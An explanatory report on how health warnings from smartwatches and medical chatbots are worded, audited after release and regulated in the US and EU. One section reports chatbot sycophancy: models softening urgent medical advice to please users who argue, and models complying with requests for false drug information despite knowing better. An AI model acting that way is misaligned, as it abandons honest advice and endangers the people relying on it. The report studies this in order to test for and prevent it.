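The study's participants were not ill. It ran in the autumn of 2024, so current models would probably do better on their own. They might make better choices about care, which the study's chatbots got wrong more than 40% of the time even with all the facts. But those chatbots could already name the conditions, and more medical knowledge won't make users mention a symptom they think is unimportant, though better questions might.

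### What a conversation can add

A chatbot can ask for information the user left out. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues* (2026), adding dialogue to patients' data reduced GPT-5.2's under-triage by about 80% across 1,000 simulated cases. Real users may not see a gain that large, because the dialogues were artificial. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients did better than people and poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult.

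The chatbot can also check that the user has understood. Doctors and nurses do this with a method called teach-back, in which they ask the patient to repeat the plan in their own words. A chatbot might ask, "What would make you call for help tonight?" This is better than "Is that clear?", because most people will just say yes to that. Friedemann Smith and colleagues found wide support for checking understanding, particularly when the patient isn't in the room. But in an emergency, the chatbot should skip this and get the person to call an ambulance.

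Chatbots can adjust to a user's reading level, but they don't always do so unasked. *Large Language Models for Generating Patient Education Materials* (2026) reviewed 30 studies, most of which found that the text was harder than the recommended sixth-grade level. In 22 of the 30 studies, the researchers used a single prompt, so a follow-up request for simpler language might have helped. Simplifying a warning can also remove important instructions. "Watch for swelling" is easier to read than "call the same day if your ankles swell", but it leaves out what the user should do if swelling appears.

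### When the user wants to hear that it's nothing

The greatest risk of giving a warning in conversation is that the chatbot may soften it to please a user who argues, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Suppose a chatbot correctly advises someone with chest pressure to go to the emergency department, and the user replies, "It's probably just stress, right?" The advice should stay the same because the reply contains no new medical fact.

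Training can encourage chatbots to go along with users. Developers tune chatbots on people's ratings of answers, and Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that people sometimes prefer a convincing answer that agrees with them to a correct one. Shan Chen and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write medical advice that treated a brand-name drug and its generic version as different medicines. The GPT models they tested complied every time, even though they could match the brand and generic names. Those models are now old, and the requests were for false information rather than comfort, so the study shows only that a model's knowledge doesn't always stop it from going along with the user.

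Bean and colleagues saw participants ask leading questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which narrowed the answers they got. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health and found that a friend's opinion changed its advice mainly in borderline cases.

A developer could let the chatbot lower the urgency of its advice only when the user supplies a fact that lowers the risk. "My test came back negative" may qualify, but "I really don't want to go to the hospital" doesn't. The chatbot can still kindly acknowledge that the hospital is frightening and expensive, then repeat the advice and help the person find someone to go with them. To test this rule, the developer could run the same case with and without a plea for reassurance and count how often the advice is less urgent with the plea.

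### Disclaimers

A specific warning addresses the person's own problem, whereas a general disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes" or "this is not medical advice", applies equally to every answer. The Guardian's 2026 series of reports on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, shows why this difference matters.

In January, the newspaper found a Google AI summary that advised people with pancreatic cancer against eating fatty food. Specialists said that doctors normally tell these patients the reverse, and that following the summary could make them more likely to die, according to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots and that the vast majority of its summaries are "factual and helpful", Search Engine Journal reported. Google later removed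 the summaries for two searches about normal ranges for liver tests, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026).

Gregory's February article in the Guardian, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, reported that users saw no disclaimers when they first received medical advice, and that the disclaimers appeared below the summaries in smaller, lighter type. Google did not deny either point, according to the Irish Examiner's reprint. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at MIT, told Gregory that disclaimers interrupt people's automatic trust and prompt them to think more critically.

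A prominent disclaimer may work the first few times, but people tend to stop noticing a message that never changes, and making it bigger adds no information. It would not have shown a patient with pancreatic cancer which sentence was wrong. For the liver tests, a specific caution would have been far more useful: "Normal ranges differ between laboratories, so compare your result with the range printed on your report." This gives the reader something to check and appears only where it applies.

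General disclaimers are still useful because no developer can foresee every error, and they should be easy to see. But a company shouldn't count one as a warning, and ending a reply with "consult a professional" doesn't replace telling someone to call a doctor today.

### When no warning comes

During set-up, Apple reminds owners that the watch won't notify everyone with hypertension. The reminder is specific and true, but easy to forget, because owners read it once or click past it while getting a new watch to work. It matters months later, when no alert has come and they are deciding whether to bother with a blood pressure check. There seems to be no published test of whether owners remember it by then.

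Research on medical tests suggests that such a reminder can work if it comes with the result. Theresa Marteau and colleagues (2001) asked British women what a normal cervical smear result meant. About half understood that some risk of cancer remained, compared with about 70% when the researchers added a sentence explaining that a normal result means a low risk. The study measured what the women understood, but not what they did.

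False reassurance can also affect behavior. Cristina Renzi and colleagues (2015) reviewed studies of people whose doctors had investigated possible cancer symptoms and found no cancer. Some later delayed seeking help because they thought the all-clear covered new symptoms, or because they feared seeming too worried.

A watch has no obvious moment to show such a sentence when it hasn't sent an alert. The maker could send a yearly message: "Your watch has not sent you a blood pressure alert this year. It misses about 6 in 10 people with high blood pressure, so check yours with a cuff." The blood pressure screen could also show this caution instead of a green tick. Adding a caution is easier for a chatbot, which usually reassures people in words. Whenever it tells someone that a symptom is probably harmless, it can add how long the symptom should last and what to do if it lasts longer.

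### A sample warning from a watch

The two messages below are untested illustrations. Before using them, an AI maker would need doctors to check the medical content and ordinary users to try the wording.

The first is for a watch that looks for a weak heart, like the system Kwon and colleagues tested. About 5% of its warnings would be true, as in the earlier estimate for ordinary wearers. The wearer feels well and didn't ask for the check.

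| Sentence | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| Your watch's heart recording today showed a pattern that can be a sign of a weak heart. | It covers what the watch detected and what that may mean, without implying a diagnosis. |
| If you feel well, this is not an emergency. | Chernoff felt well and went to the emergency department anyway. |
| If you faint, have chest pain or struggle to breathe while resting, call 911 now. | These symptoms need urgent care whatever the watch found. The sentence comes before the chance so that a low number doesn't persuade anyone to wait. |
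| Of every 100 people like you who get this message, about 5 have a weak heart and 95 do not. | It gives both counts, so that readers don't guess a much higher chance. |
| Call your doctor this week and ask for an appointment within two weeks. | It gives one action and a time limit, which heart specialists would need to approve. |
| Tap here to share the recording or to find a clinic if you have no doctor. | It makes the step easier, like the map in the tetanus study. |
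| Tests can show whether your heart is weak, and medicines can help if it is. | People are more likely to act if they know that the action works. |
| If you become breathless on stairs or when lying flat, or your ankles swell, call your doctor the same day. | These symptoms make a weak heart more likely, so the original time limit no longer applies. |
| If the tests are normal, this was probably a false alarm. | It answers Neighbour's question about how to know if the warning was wrong. |
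| This check can't detect a heart attack or blocked arteries. | It stops people from treating the watch as a general heart test. |

Ten sentences are too many for a watch face. The watch could show the first three and leave the rest for the phone.

### A sample reply from a chatbot

The second message answers a user who has written only, "I have a really bad headache."

> Call 911 now if the headache reached its worst within five minutes, or if you feel confused, are weak on one side, or have a fever with a stiff neck. Most headaches are harmless, but I can't tell yet whether yours is. If you leave this chat, see a doctor today if the headache is getting worse, or tomorrow if it hasn't eased. How did it start, and what were you doing at the time?

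The danger signs come first because a person with a bleed in the brain may not read any further. The list is short, and a user can check every sign without equipment. A developer should set the emergency number from the user's location to avoid the kind of mix-up reported in Bean and colleagues' study.

The second sentence offers some reassurance but doesn't draw a conclusion, because a severe headache alone isn't enough to support one. It gives no percentage because the chatbot can't reliably calculate one from the user's six words. The third sentence is a fallback for users who close the app without answering. It has two time limits because "if it doesn't get better" would leave them to decide how long to wait.

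The question comes last because people usually reply to the last thing they read. It deliberately repeats part of the first danger sign, because someone who skimmed the opening may still write that the pain hit "like a blow" while they were lifting a box. The chatbot should then tell them to call an ambulance. The question is also open, so a hopeful user can't just answer "no". If the user replies "It's just a migraine, isn't it?", the chatbot still doesn't know how the headache began and should ask again before agreeing.

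## How can warnings be checked once millions of people receive them?

A maker can easily count the warnings it sends, but it rarely learns which recipients were ill, and it knows even less about the people it didn't warn. Pre-release results can't replace this information, because buyers differ from trial participants and the software keeps changing. The maker therefore has to test some people who got a warning and some who didn't, and compare what happens to the two groups.

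### Why ordinary use data mislead

People who get a warning are much more likely than others to get tested, so a detector's accuracy calculated from those test results will be wrong. This error is called verification bias.

Apple's hypertension trial avoided this error because every participant used a cuff, whether or not the watch would have warned them. Suppose instead that only 80% of the warned people and 10% of the others had measured their blood pressure. The results would have included about 193 people with hypertension whom the watch had warned and 34 whom it had missed, so its sensitivity would have appeared to be 85% instead of the true 41%. Specificity would have appeared to be 60% instead of 92%. The positive predictive value would still have been correct, at 71%, because it is calculated only from people who were warned.

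Researchers can correct for this by weighting each tested person to represent untested people in the same group, warned or unwarned. In this example, each unwarned person who was tested would count ten times and each warned person 1.25 times. But the correction works only if the warning is the only reason some people were more likely to be tested. People with symptoms or a family history of heart disease are also more likely to be tested, and the maker rarely knows who they are.

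Even the predictive value is uncertain if few warned people report back. In the Apple Heart Study, only 450 of the 2,161 people notified returned a usable ECG patch, and 34% of those patches showed atrial fibrillation. The share among everyone notified could therefore be anywhere from 7%, if none of the other 1,711 people had it, to 86%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the data alone can't rule them out. In the study of Huawei watches that Hudock and colleagues describe, a larger share of people followed up, which narrows the range to between 54% and 92%.

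The people who stay silent may also differ from those who respond. In *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026*, Boxall (2026), a technology journalist, describes seeing a doctor because of data from his wearables. Staff at several appointments told him that such devices weren't very reliable, and their own tests found nothing wrong. Most people with the same experience would tell nobody, and the maker would count them as satisfied users.

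### Testing people who got no warning

The most direct way to estimate how many cases the warnings miss is to test a random sample of unwarned users. Suppose a watch checks a million people for a rare condition and warns 10,000 of them, of whom 500 turn out to be ill. If 1 in 1,000 of the unwarned people is also ill, testing 10,000 of them will find about 10 missed cases. That implies roughly 990 missed cases among all the unwarned users, so the watch's sensitivity, the share of ill people it warned, is about 34% (500 of 1,490). Because this estimate rests on only 10 missed cases, the true sensitivity could easily be anywhere from 22% to 50%.

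The test has to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly labelled 1% of healthy people as ill, it would produce about 100 false cases among those 10,000 people, alongside the 10 real ones. Anyone who tested positive would need a second test before the maker counted them as a missed case.

For common conditions, this kind of check is much cheaper. About 21% of people who get no hypertension alert from an Apple Watch probably have hypertension. Sending blood pressure cuffs to 500 of them would measure that share to within about four percentage points, if they all used the cuffs.

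A maker can also test more of the people who scored just below the warning threshold. In the rare-condition example, suppose the highest-scoring tenth of unwarned users had 80% of the missed cases. If half of the 10,000 tests went to that tenth, the maker would find about 41 missed cases instead of 10. A lower threshold would also catch the cases in that tenth first. The estimate of total missed cases would improve by only about a quarter, because it would still depend on the roughly one case found among everyone else.

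When a sample contains no cases, the rule of three gives the highest rate that is still plausible. If *n* people have a test and none is ill, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/*n*. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* people are healthy is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

A maker that tests 300 unwarned users and finds no missed cases can say only that it probably misses fewer than 1 in 100. Among a million such users, that could still be 10,000 people. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it would need to test about 30,000 without finding a missed case.

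The rule applies only to separate, randomly chosen cases. In the ChatGPT Health study, none of 128 responses about strokes and three other emergencies underestimated the urgency. But those responses came from variations on a handful of cases, so the upper limit on the error rate is much higher than the 2.3% the rule would give.

### Using health records

With users' permission, a maker or an independent researcher could link warnings to medical records and see who later received a diagnosis. This covers far more people than a testing program, including those who never answer surveys. But records contain only the illnesses that doctors found, and doctors look harder for illness in people who report a warning. Comparing rates of events such as strokes is fairer, because most people who have a stroke go to a hospital whether or not their watch warned them.

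Studies of health records also have trouble showing cause. Hudock and colleagues cite one that found no change in the number of atrial fibrillation diagnoses in the year after the FDA cleared the Apple Watch to detect it. Too few people may have owned the watch to change the national figures. Another found that patients with atrial fibrillation who used wearables used slightly more health care than similar patients who didn't, but the wearable users may have been more worried to begin with.

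El-Medany and colleagues point out that watch electrocardiograms often reach clinics as PDF files, which staff have to upload by hand or receive by email. If a patient's record doesn't mention the warning, researchers can't use that record to find out what the warning led to.

### Measuring whether a warning helps

Even if a detector is accurate, its warnings may do no good. Before release, a maker can run the system silently, so that it identifies the people it would warn but sends them nothing. Researchers then find out who was ill. The test shows how accurate the system is among real users and how many people it would send to clinics each week.

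Silent running raises an ethical problem, because the system may detect a dangerous condition and tell nobody. It is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether the warnings are right, and when the maker has agreed in advance to contact people whose results are most serious. Silent running also can't show how people react to warnings, because they don't receive any.

The maker can randomly give users different wordings to see which leads more of them to see a doctor. Suppose 24% of warned people see a doctor, as in the Omron study in Japan, and the maker hopes a clearer message will raise this to 28%. To detect that difference, it would need about 1,900 warned people for each wording. If the watch warned people as rarely as in the Apple Heart Study, testing two wordings would take about 730,000 wearers over four months. A large watch company could run a trial of that size much more easily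 than a university could.

In the trial, the maker should record doctor visits separately for people who turn out to be ill and people who don't, because a frightening message may send more people to the doctor, including many who are healthy.

Makers can also randomize thresholds. If a system now warns above 5% and its maker is considering 3%, the system could warn a random half of the people whose estimated chance falls between the two. Comparing the halves would show how many diagnoses and how many unnecessary tests the extra warnings lead to. The threshold formula uses both numbers, which makers otherwise have to guess. A maker that doesn't want to randomize could compare people just above the existing threshold with people just below it, who should be nearly alike except for the warning.

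A company could also release a feature in different regions at different times, in random order, and use hospitals in the regions still waiting as the comparison. It could stop the release if emergency departments filled up. Companies often stagger releases anyway. Mehta reports that Google gave its new health features to Pixel Watch owners in September 2026 and promised them to users of its cheaper Fitbit Air later, for a fee. But owners of the two devices probably differ in income and health, so comparing them would show little about the features.

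Trials that measure health outcomes, such as Heartline, provide the strongest evidence, but the effects may be too small for even a large trial to detect. El-Medany and colleagues describe a computer simulation of 30 million people aged 65 and over, in which screening with wrist devices prevented about 20 to 23 strokes per 100,000 people each year and caused 20 to 44 additional major bleeds. The preferred screening method still seemed worth the cost, at about $58,000 for each year of healthy life gained. If about 6 in 1,000 people a year would otherwise have a stroke, a trial would need to follow roughly two million people in each group for a year to confirm such a small reduction in strokes. A simulation is far cheaper, but its results depend on assumptions about how accurate the devices are and what people do after a warning.

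Trials of hypertension warnings could be much smaller. Researchers could randomly turn the alerts on for half of the participants and measure everyone's blood pressure a year later. Lowering blood pressure is known to prevent strokes, so they wouldn't have to wait for strokes to occur.

### What to measure

Six measures would cover most of what a maker needs to know:

| Measure | Where the data come from | A figure for comparison |
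|---|---|---|
| Predictive value in each group of users | Tests on a random sample of warned people | Apple's hypertension alerts: about 47% under age 30, 81% from age 60 |
| Appropriate care-seeking | Surveys and records, separately for ill and healthy people | Omron study: 23.5% of people alerted saw a doctor |
| People tested per true case | Surveys and records | Omron study: about 8 per diagnosis |
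| Delay in true cases | Dates of the first warning and of treatment | Omron study: a median of 28 days to the first visit |
| Distress | Questionnaires soon after the warning and a year later | Danish breast screening: worse off three years after a false positive |
| Users who switch warnings off | Device settings | The maker's own figures before each update |

Small trials can't show precisely how well a system works for each group. Apple's trial analyzed about 200 Asian participants. In the clearance document that FDA published, Apple concludes that the feature performed "on par" for Asian and non-Asian participants after adjusting for age, weight and other differences. But the adjusted sensitivity was 1.42 times as high for non-Asian participants as for Asian participants, with a confidence interval from 0.86 to 2.35. The feature could be equally sensitive in both groups or miss hypertension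 far more often in Asian users. Data from a few thousand buyers could show which is true.

Makers should also count the people who get no result from the system. PMDA, Japan's regulator, found that the watches of 83 of the 1,942 participants in Apple's trial (4%) collected too little data. The trial asked people to wear the watch for at least 12 hours a day, so the problem is probably more common among ordinary owners. These people get no alert and may take that as good news. A maker could identify them without testing anyone.

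Distress is easy to measure badly, as the breast screening studies showed. Hudock and colleagues cite a study in which smartwatch alerts had no significant effect on people's anxiety scores but made them feel less physically healthy.

The number of users who switch warnings off also needs interpretation, because people do so for different reasons. Some have been diagnosed and no longer need the feature, but a user who switches it off after three false alarms may miss a real one later.

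### When the model, the sensor or the users change

Drift is a change in a system's accuracy after release. A software update or a new sensor can cause it. El-Medany and colleagues describe a study of AI that reads hospital electrocardiograms for signs of a weak heart. Given one patient with the condition and one without, the AI rated the first as more likely to have it about 88% of the time. This fell to 82% on Apple Watch recordings and 75% on recordings from another portable device. Retraining on each device's recordings raised the figures to 85% and 86%, respectively.

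Alerts can also become less reliable even if nobody changes the system. Apple's hypertension alerts are meant only for people who haven't been diagnosed with hypertension, and about 29% of eligible Americans have the condition. If everyone correctly warned in the first month got a diagnosis and stopped using the feature, only about 19% of the remaining users would have hypertension, so later alerts would be right less often.

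The share of users who get a warning can hide a serious fault, although it is the easiest figure to watch. A detector with the accuracy of Apple's feature would warn 8.0% of users if 1% of them had the condition. If an update halved its sensitivity without affecting its specificity, it would still warn 7.8%, because nearly all of its warnings are false alarms. The maker would hardly notice from this figure that the detector was missing half of the cases it used to catch.

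A better check is to keep recordings from people whose health is known and run each new version of the software on those recordings. Old recordings can't be used to test a new sensor, so people have to wear the new device.

### Why a chatbot needs both a fixed test and live audits

A chatbot's developer may change the model or its instructions many times a year. Even an instruction to be brief can change how readily the chatbot recommends care. The developer therefore needs a standing set of test cases, with answers that doctors have agreed on, to run before releasing each change.

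The set would need about 430 different emergencies for each version to reliably detect a rise in missed emergencies from 5% to 10%. Running both versions on the same cases and examining only those where their advice differs could reduce that number. The developer should also run each case several times, since a chatbot can give different answers to the same message.

A fixed test gradually becomes less useful because developers may tune the chatbot to its cases, perhaps without meaning to. An outside group should therefore keep some cases secret and regularly replace others. Test cases also differ in form from real conversations, which can change the measured error rate considerably.

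Live audits, in which clinicians read a sample of real conversations, can find problems that nobody thought to test for. But missed emergencies are rare. If 1% of health questions are urgent and the chatbot misses a tenth of them, clinicians would have to read about 1,000 health conversations to find one. They could use another AI system to pick out conversations that might be urgent, but they should also read a random sample of the rest. If they read only the flagged conversations, verification bias would arise again, because they would never see the emergencies the system missed.

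The conversation alone may not show whether the chatbot's advice was right. A user who was told to rest and never came back may have recovered or may be in the hospital. With the user's permission, the chatbot could ask the next day what happened, although the people worst affected are the least likely to reply.

### Privacy and consent

Checking these warnings requires the information that people may least want to share. Apple's privacy rules protect its users but keep the company from measuring how well its alerts work.

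Chatbot users may have less privacy protection than they expect. Liu writes in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* that HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, generally covers only organizations such as hospitals and insurers and the companies that work for them. Many conversations between consumers and chatbots fall outside it. Companies may keep these conversations to improve their models, and some may use them for advertising or profiling.

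A maker should therefore keep its request for permission to follow up separate from any request to use data for training or marketing. An independent research group could link the warnings to medical records and give the maker only totals, such as how many warned people in each age group were ill. For rare diseases, even totals can reveal someone's identity, so the group would have to combine small categories.

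People who agree to take part will not be typical. El-Medany and colleagues note that US owners of wearable devices already tend to be younger, richer and better educated than average, and volunteers among them may be even less typical. Paying for the follow-up test and making it easy to take would bring in more people.

Experiments also need users' consent. A general notice at set-up is probably enough for comparing two reasonable wordings. Withholding a warning is more serious, so users should agree to it explicitly, and an ethics committee should decide when the evidence is strong enough to stop the experiment and warn everyone.

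### What the FDA requires for a medical device

In the US, the evidence a maker must provide depends mainly on what the maker says the product is for. Apple presented its hypertension feature as a medical device, and the FDA cleared it in September 2025 as moderate-risk software that people can use without a prescription. Apple had to supply trial results, an analysis by subgroup and tests of whether ordinary people understood the feature. It must also report certain injuries and malfunctions, and its labelling must not be misleading.

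The FDA's clearance letter does not require a study of how well the alerts work among buyers. Injury reports are unlikely to show this, because a device that detects 41% of cases is working as intended when it misses someone. Japan's PMDA went a little further, approving the feature on the condition that Apple work with medical societies to make sure users and doctors understand it.

The clearance also covers Apple's plan for later changes, called a predetermined change control plan. Without applying again, Apple may retrain the model, add demographic data, change when the watch sends an alert, and reduce the amount of data the watch needs before it can send one. Apple can't let the algorithm keep learning on people's watches, so it has to finalize and test each version before release.

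To test a software change, participants wear one watch while Apple collects data every day. To test new hardware, they wear two watches, one on each wrist, and swap them on day 15 of 30 so that differences between the wrists cancel out. Each new version must match the original release within a set margin. This is a sensible safeguard, because if each version only had to come within two points of the one before, five updates could lower sensitivity by ten points without any version failing its test. The public summary does not give the margin, so outsiders can't tell how large a loss the plan allows.

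### What a wellness product may say

A company can avoid nearly all of this by offering its product for general wellness. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued on January 6, covers low-risk products intended only to support a healthy lifestyle. The FDA does not intend to check whether these products meet the rules for medical devices, including the duty to report injuries. The FDA also says that a product's inclusion in the guidance doesn't show that the product is safe or effective.

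The FDA's new guidance lets wellness products estimate blood pressure with an optical sensor. Six months earlier, the agency had sent the wearables company WHOOP a warning letter about its blood pressure feature. Blank Rome's *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech* describes the guidance as a step back from the position in that letter. If a product displays values like those doctors use, the maker must have validated them, but its own testing can be enough and it doesn't have to publish the results.

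A wellness product may tell users that "evaluation by a healthcare professional may be helpful", but the notification must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or mention a clinical threshold. The policy also doesn't cover products that recommend a specific medical action.

These limits conflict with the evidence on how to write a warning. In a wellness message, a company can't tell people that they may have hypertension, or that 7 in 10 people who get the message have it. It can only suggest that a doctor might help, and the user has to guess why. The FDA presumably wants to stop companies from making medical claims without evidence, but the rule also keeps an honest company from explaining what its notification means.

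The boundary is also unclear. A product intended for screening or medical alerts is not a wellness product, yet a wellness product may detect an unusual reading and suggest seeing a doctor. The law firm Covington expects the policy to help innovation but finds ambiguities that may be hard to handle in practice (*FDA issues revised guidance on general wellness products*, 2026).

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* explains that the law exempts software from the device rules if it promotes a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. When software connects lifestyle with a chronic disease, the FDA merely chooses not to enforce those rules, so a later administration could start enforcing them.

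### What the public knows about Google's Blood Pressure Trends

*Track subtle changes in your body with Health Guardian features* (Thng, 2026) announced Google's Blood Pressure Trends in August as one of its Health Guardian features. A watch measures the wearer's pulse and movement for a month, estimates the trend in their blood pressure and reports it in a monthly summary.

According to the announcement's small print, the feature is for general wellness and is "not a prescreener for hypertension". But the headline on Mehta's article was "Your Pixel Watch now flags your risk of hypertension and diabetes", and many owners will probably understand the feature that way. Thng somewhat encourages this reading by noting that six in ten people don't realize when their blood pressure has risen, and suggesting that users confirm a pattern with a home monitor or consult a professional.

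Here is what a buyer can find out about Google's feature and Apple's:

| | Apple's hypertension alerts | Google's Blood Pressure Trends |
|---|---|---|
| US status | Cleared medical device | Wellness feature |
| Accuracy of the messages | Sensitivity 41.2%, specificity 92.3% | No figures in the announcement |
| Accuracy by age, sex, race and skin tone | Published, with wide intervals for some groups | No figures in the announcement |
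| Main published comparison | Cuff readings twice a day for 30 days | Health conditions that participants reported themselves |
| Later changes to the algorithm | Must follow the agreed plan or get a new clearance | No FDA review |

According to Thng, the feature is built on WavesFM, an AI model trained on sensor data, and Google validated it in a study of hypertension among Fitbit users. *WavesFM* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the model could recognize 58 traits, such as obesity, alcohol use and medication use, in data from 11,736 people in a Fitbit hypertension study. On average, the model ranked someone with a given trait above someone without it about 77% of the time. This is useful research on a general-purpose model, but it doesn't show buyers how often the monthly summary is wrong.

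The labels are another problem, because participants with undiagnosed hypertension would report not having it and the researchers would count them as healthy. But undiagnosed people stand to gain the most from the feature. People with a diagnosis often take drugs that change the pulse, as Cao and colleagues point out, so a model might partly learn to recognize the treatment instead of the disease.

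Better evidence may come from a Google study, described by Gadgets & Wearables, of up to 10,000 Pixel Watch owners, some of whom would wear a cuff for 24 hours. The smartwatch system that Google Research announced in November 2026 had also been compared with 24-hour cuff readings in a small test. Thng's announcement mentions only WavesFM and the Fitbit study, so a buyer can't tell whether those results apply to Blood Pressure Trends.

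### What European law requires

In the EU, too, the rules depend on the product's intended purpose. The Medical Device Regulation does not cover software meant only for lifestyle and well-being. If the maker intends its software to help detect disease, an independent assessor called a notified body usually has to review it before sale. Once the software is on sale, the maker must collect data on how it performs in use, report serious incidents and update a safety report at least every two years. For most software, the safety report goes to the assessor, and to the authorities on request, so the public seldom sees it.

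Breathing Emergency Detection, another Health Guardian feature, can call an ambulance if the wearer's blood oxygen falls dangerously low and they don't respond. Thng writes that it carries the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, and that the FDA has not evaluated it. Google offers it only in certain European countries. According to the small print, body weight, disturbed breathing during sleep and wrist tattoos may make false alarms more likely. A false alarm could send an ambulance to someone who is fine, so there is good reason to check this feature more strictly than a monthly summary.

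The EU's AI Act will add duties. El-Medany and colleagues note that medical devices containing AI may count as high-risk under the Act. Makers of high-risk devices will have to monitor them throughout their lifetime and report serious incidents. As in the US, changes that the maker planned and the assessor reviewed at the start will not require a whole new assessment.

Most of this is not yet in force. The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2027 as the start date for AI in medical devices, and the European Commission later proposed delaying it until as late as August 2028. As of December 2026, the main legal duties on makers of health warnings therefore still come from device law. That law doesn't cover a general chatbot whose developer doesn't intend it for medical use, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

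### Lighter or stricter rules?

FDA commissioner Marty Makary favors a light approach to tools that simply provide information, such as ChatGPT and Google (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). He argued that the agency shouldn't shut down a product over one inaccurate result, and should promote these tools while guarding against major safety problems.

There is a good case for this view when the advice is easy to follow. A false warning that leads someone to check their blood pressure with a cuff does little harm, while delaying the feature by a year would leave some people with hypertension undiagnosed for longer. Strict rules also favor large companies, which can afford trials, and can slow down the correction of known faults. Clearance doesn't guarantee a sensitive product either, since Apple's cleared feature has a sensitivity of only 41%.

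But that 41% figure also supports stricter rules. Doctors and researchers can debate Apple's threshold because the company had to measure it. A doctor whose patient brings in a summary from Blood Pressure Trends has no comparable figures and may well dismiss it, as the staff Boxall met dismissed his data. And if nobody has to report harm from wellness products, a lack of reports doesn't show that they are safe.

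In a viewpoint article, Liu proposes stricter rules for riskier health chatbots, with reporting of harm and independent safety evaluation after release. For warnings in general, this would mean judging a product by what its messages lead people to do. A feature that calls ambulances, or tells people with chest pain that they can stay home, would need strong evidence before release. One that suggests using a blood pressure cuff could go on sale sooner, but its maker would have to publish the sensitivity and specificity of its messages and then test a sample of warned and unwarned users.

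Publishing these figures would cost Google far less than the research it has already done, but a small company might not be able to afford even a few hundred cuffs and the staff to follow up. Regulators or public research funders could run shared studies in which the same volunteers wear several companies' devices. This would cost each company less and let buyers compare the products directly.
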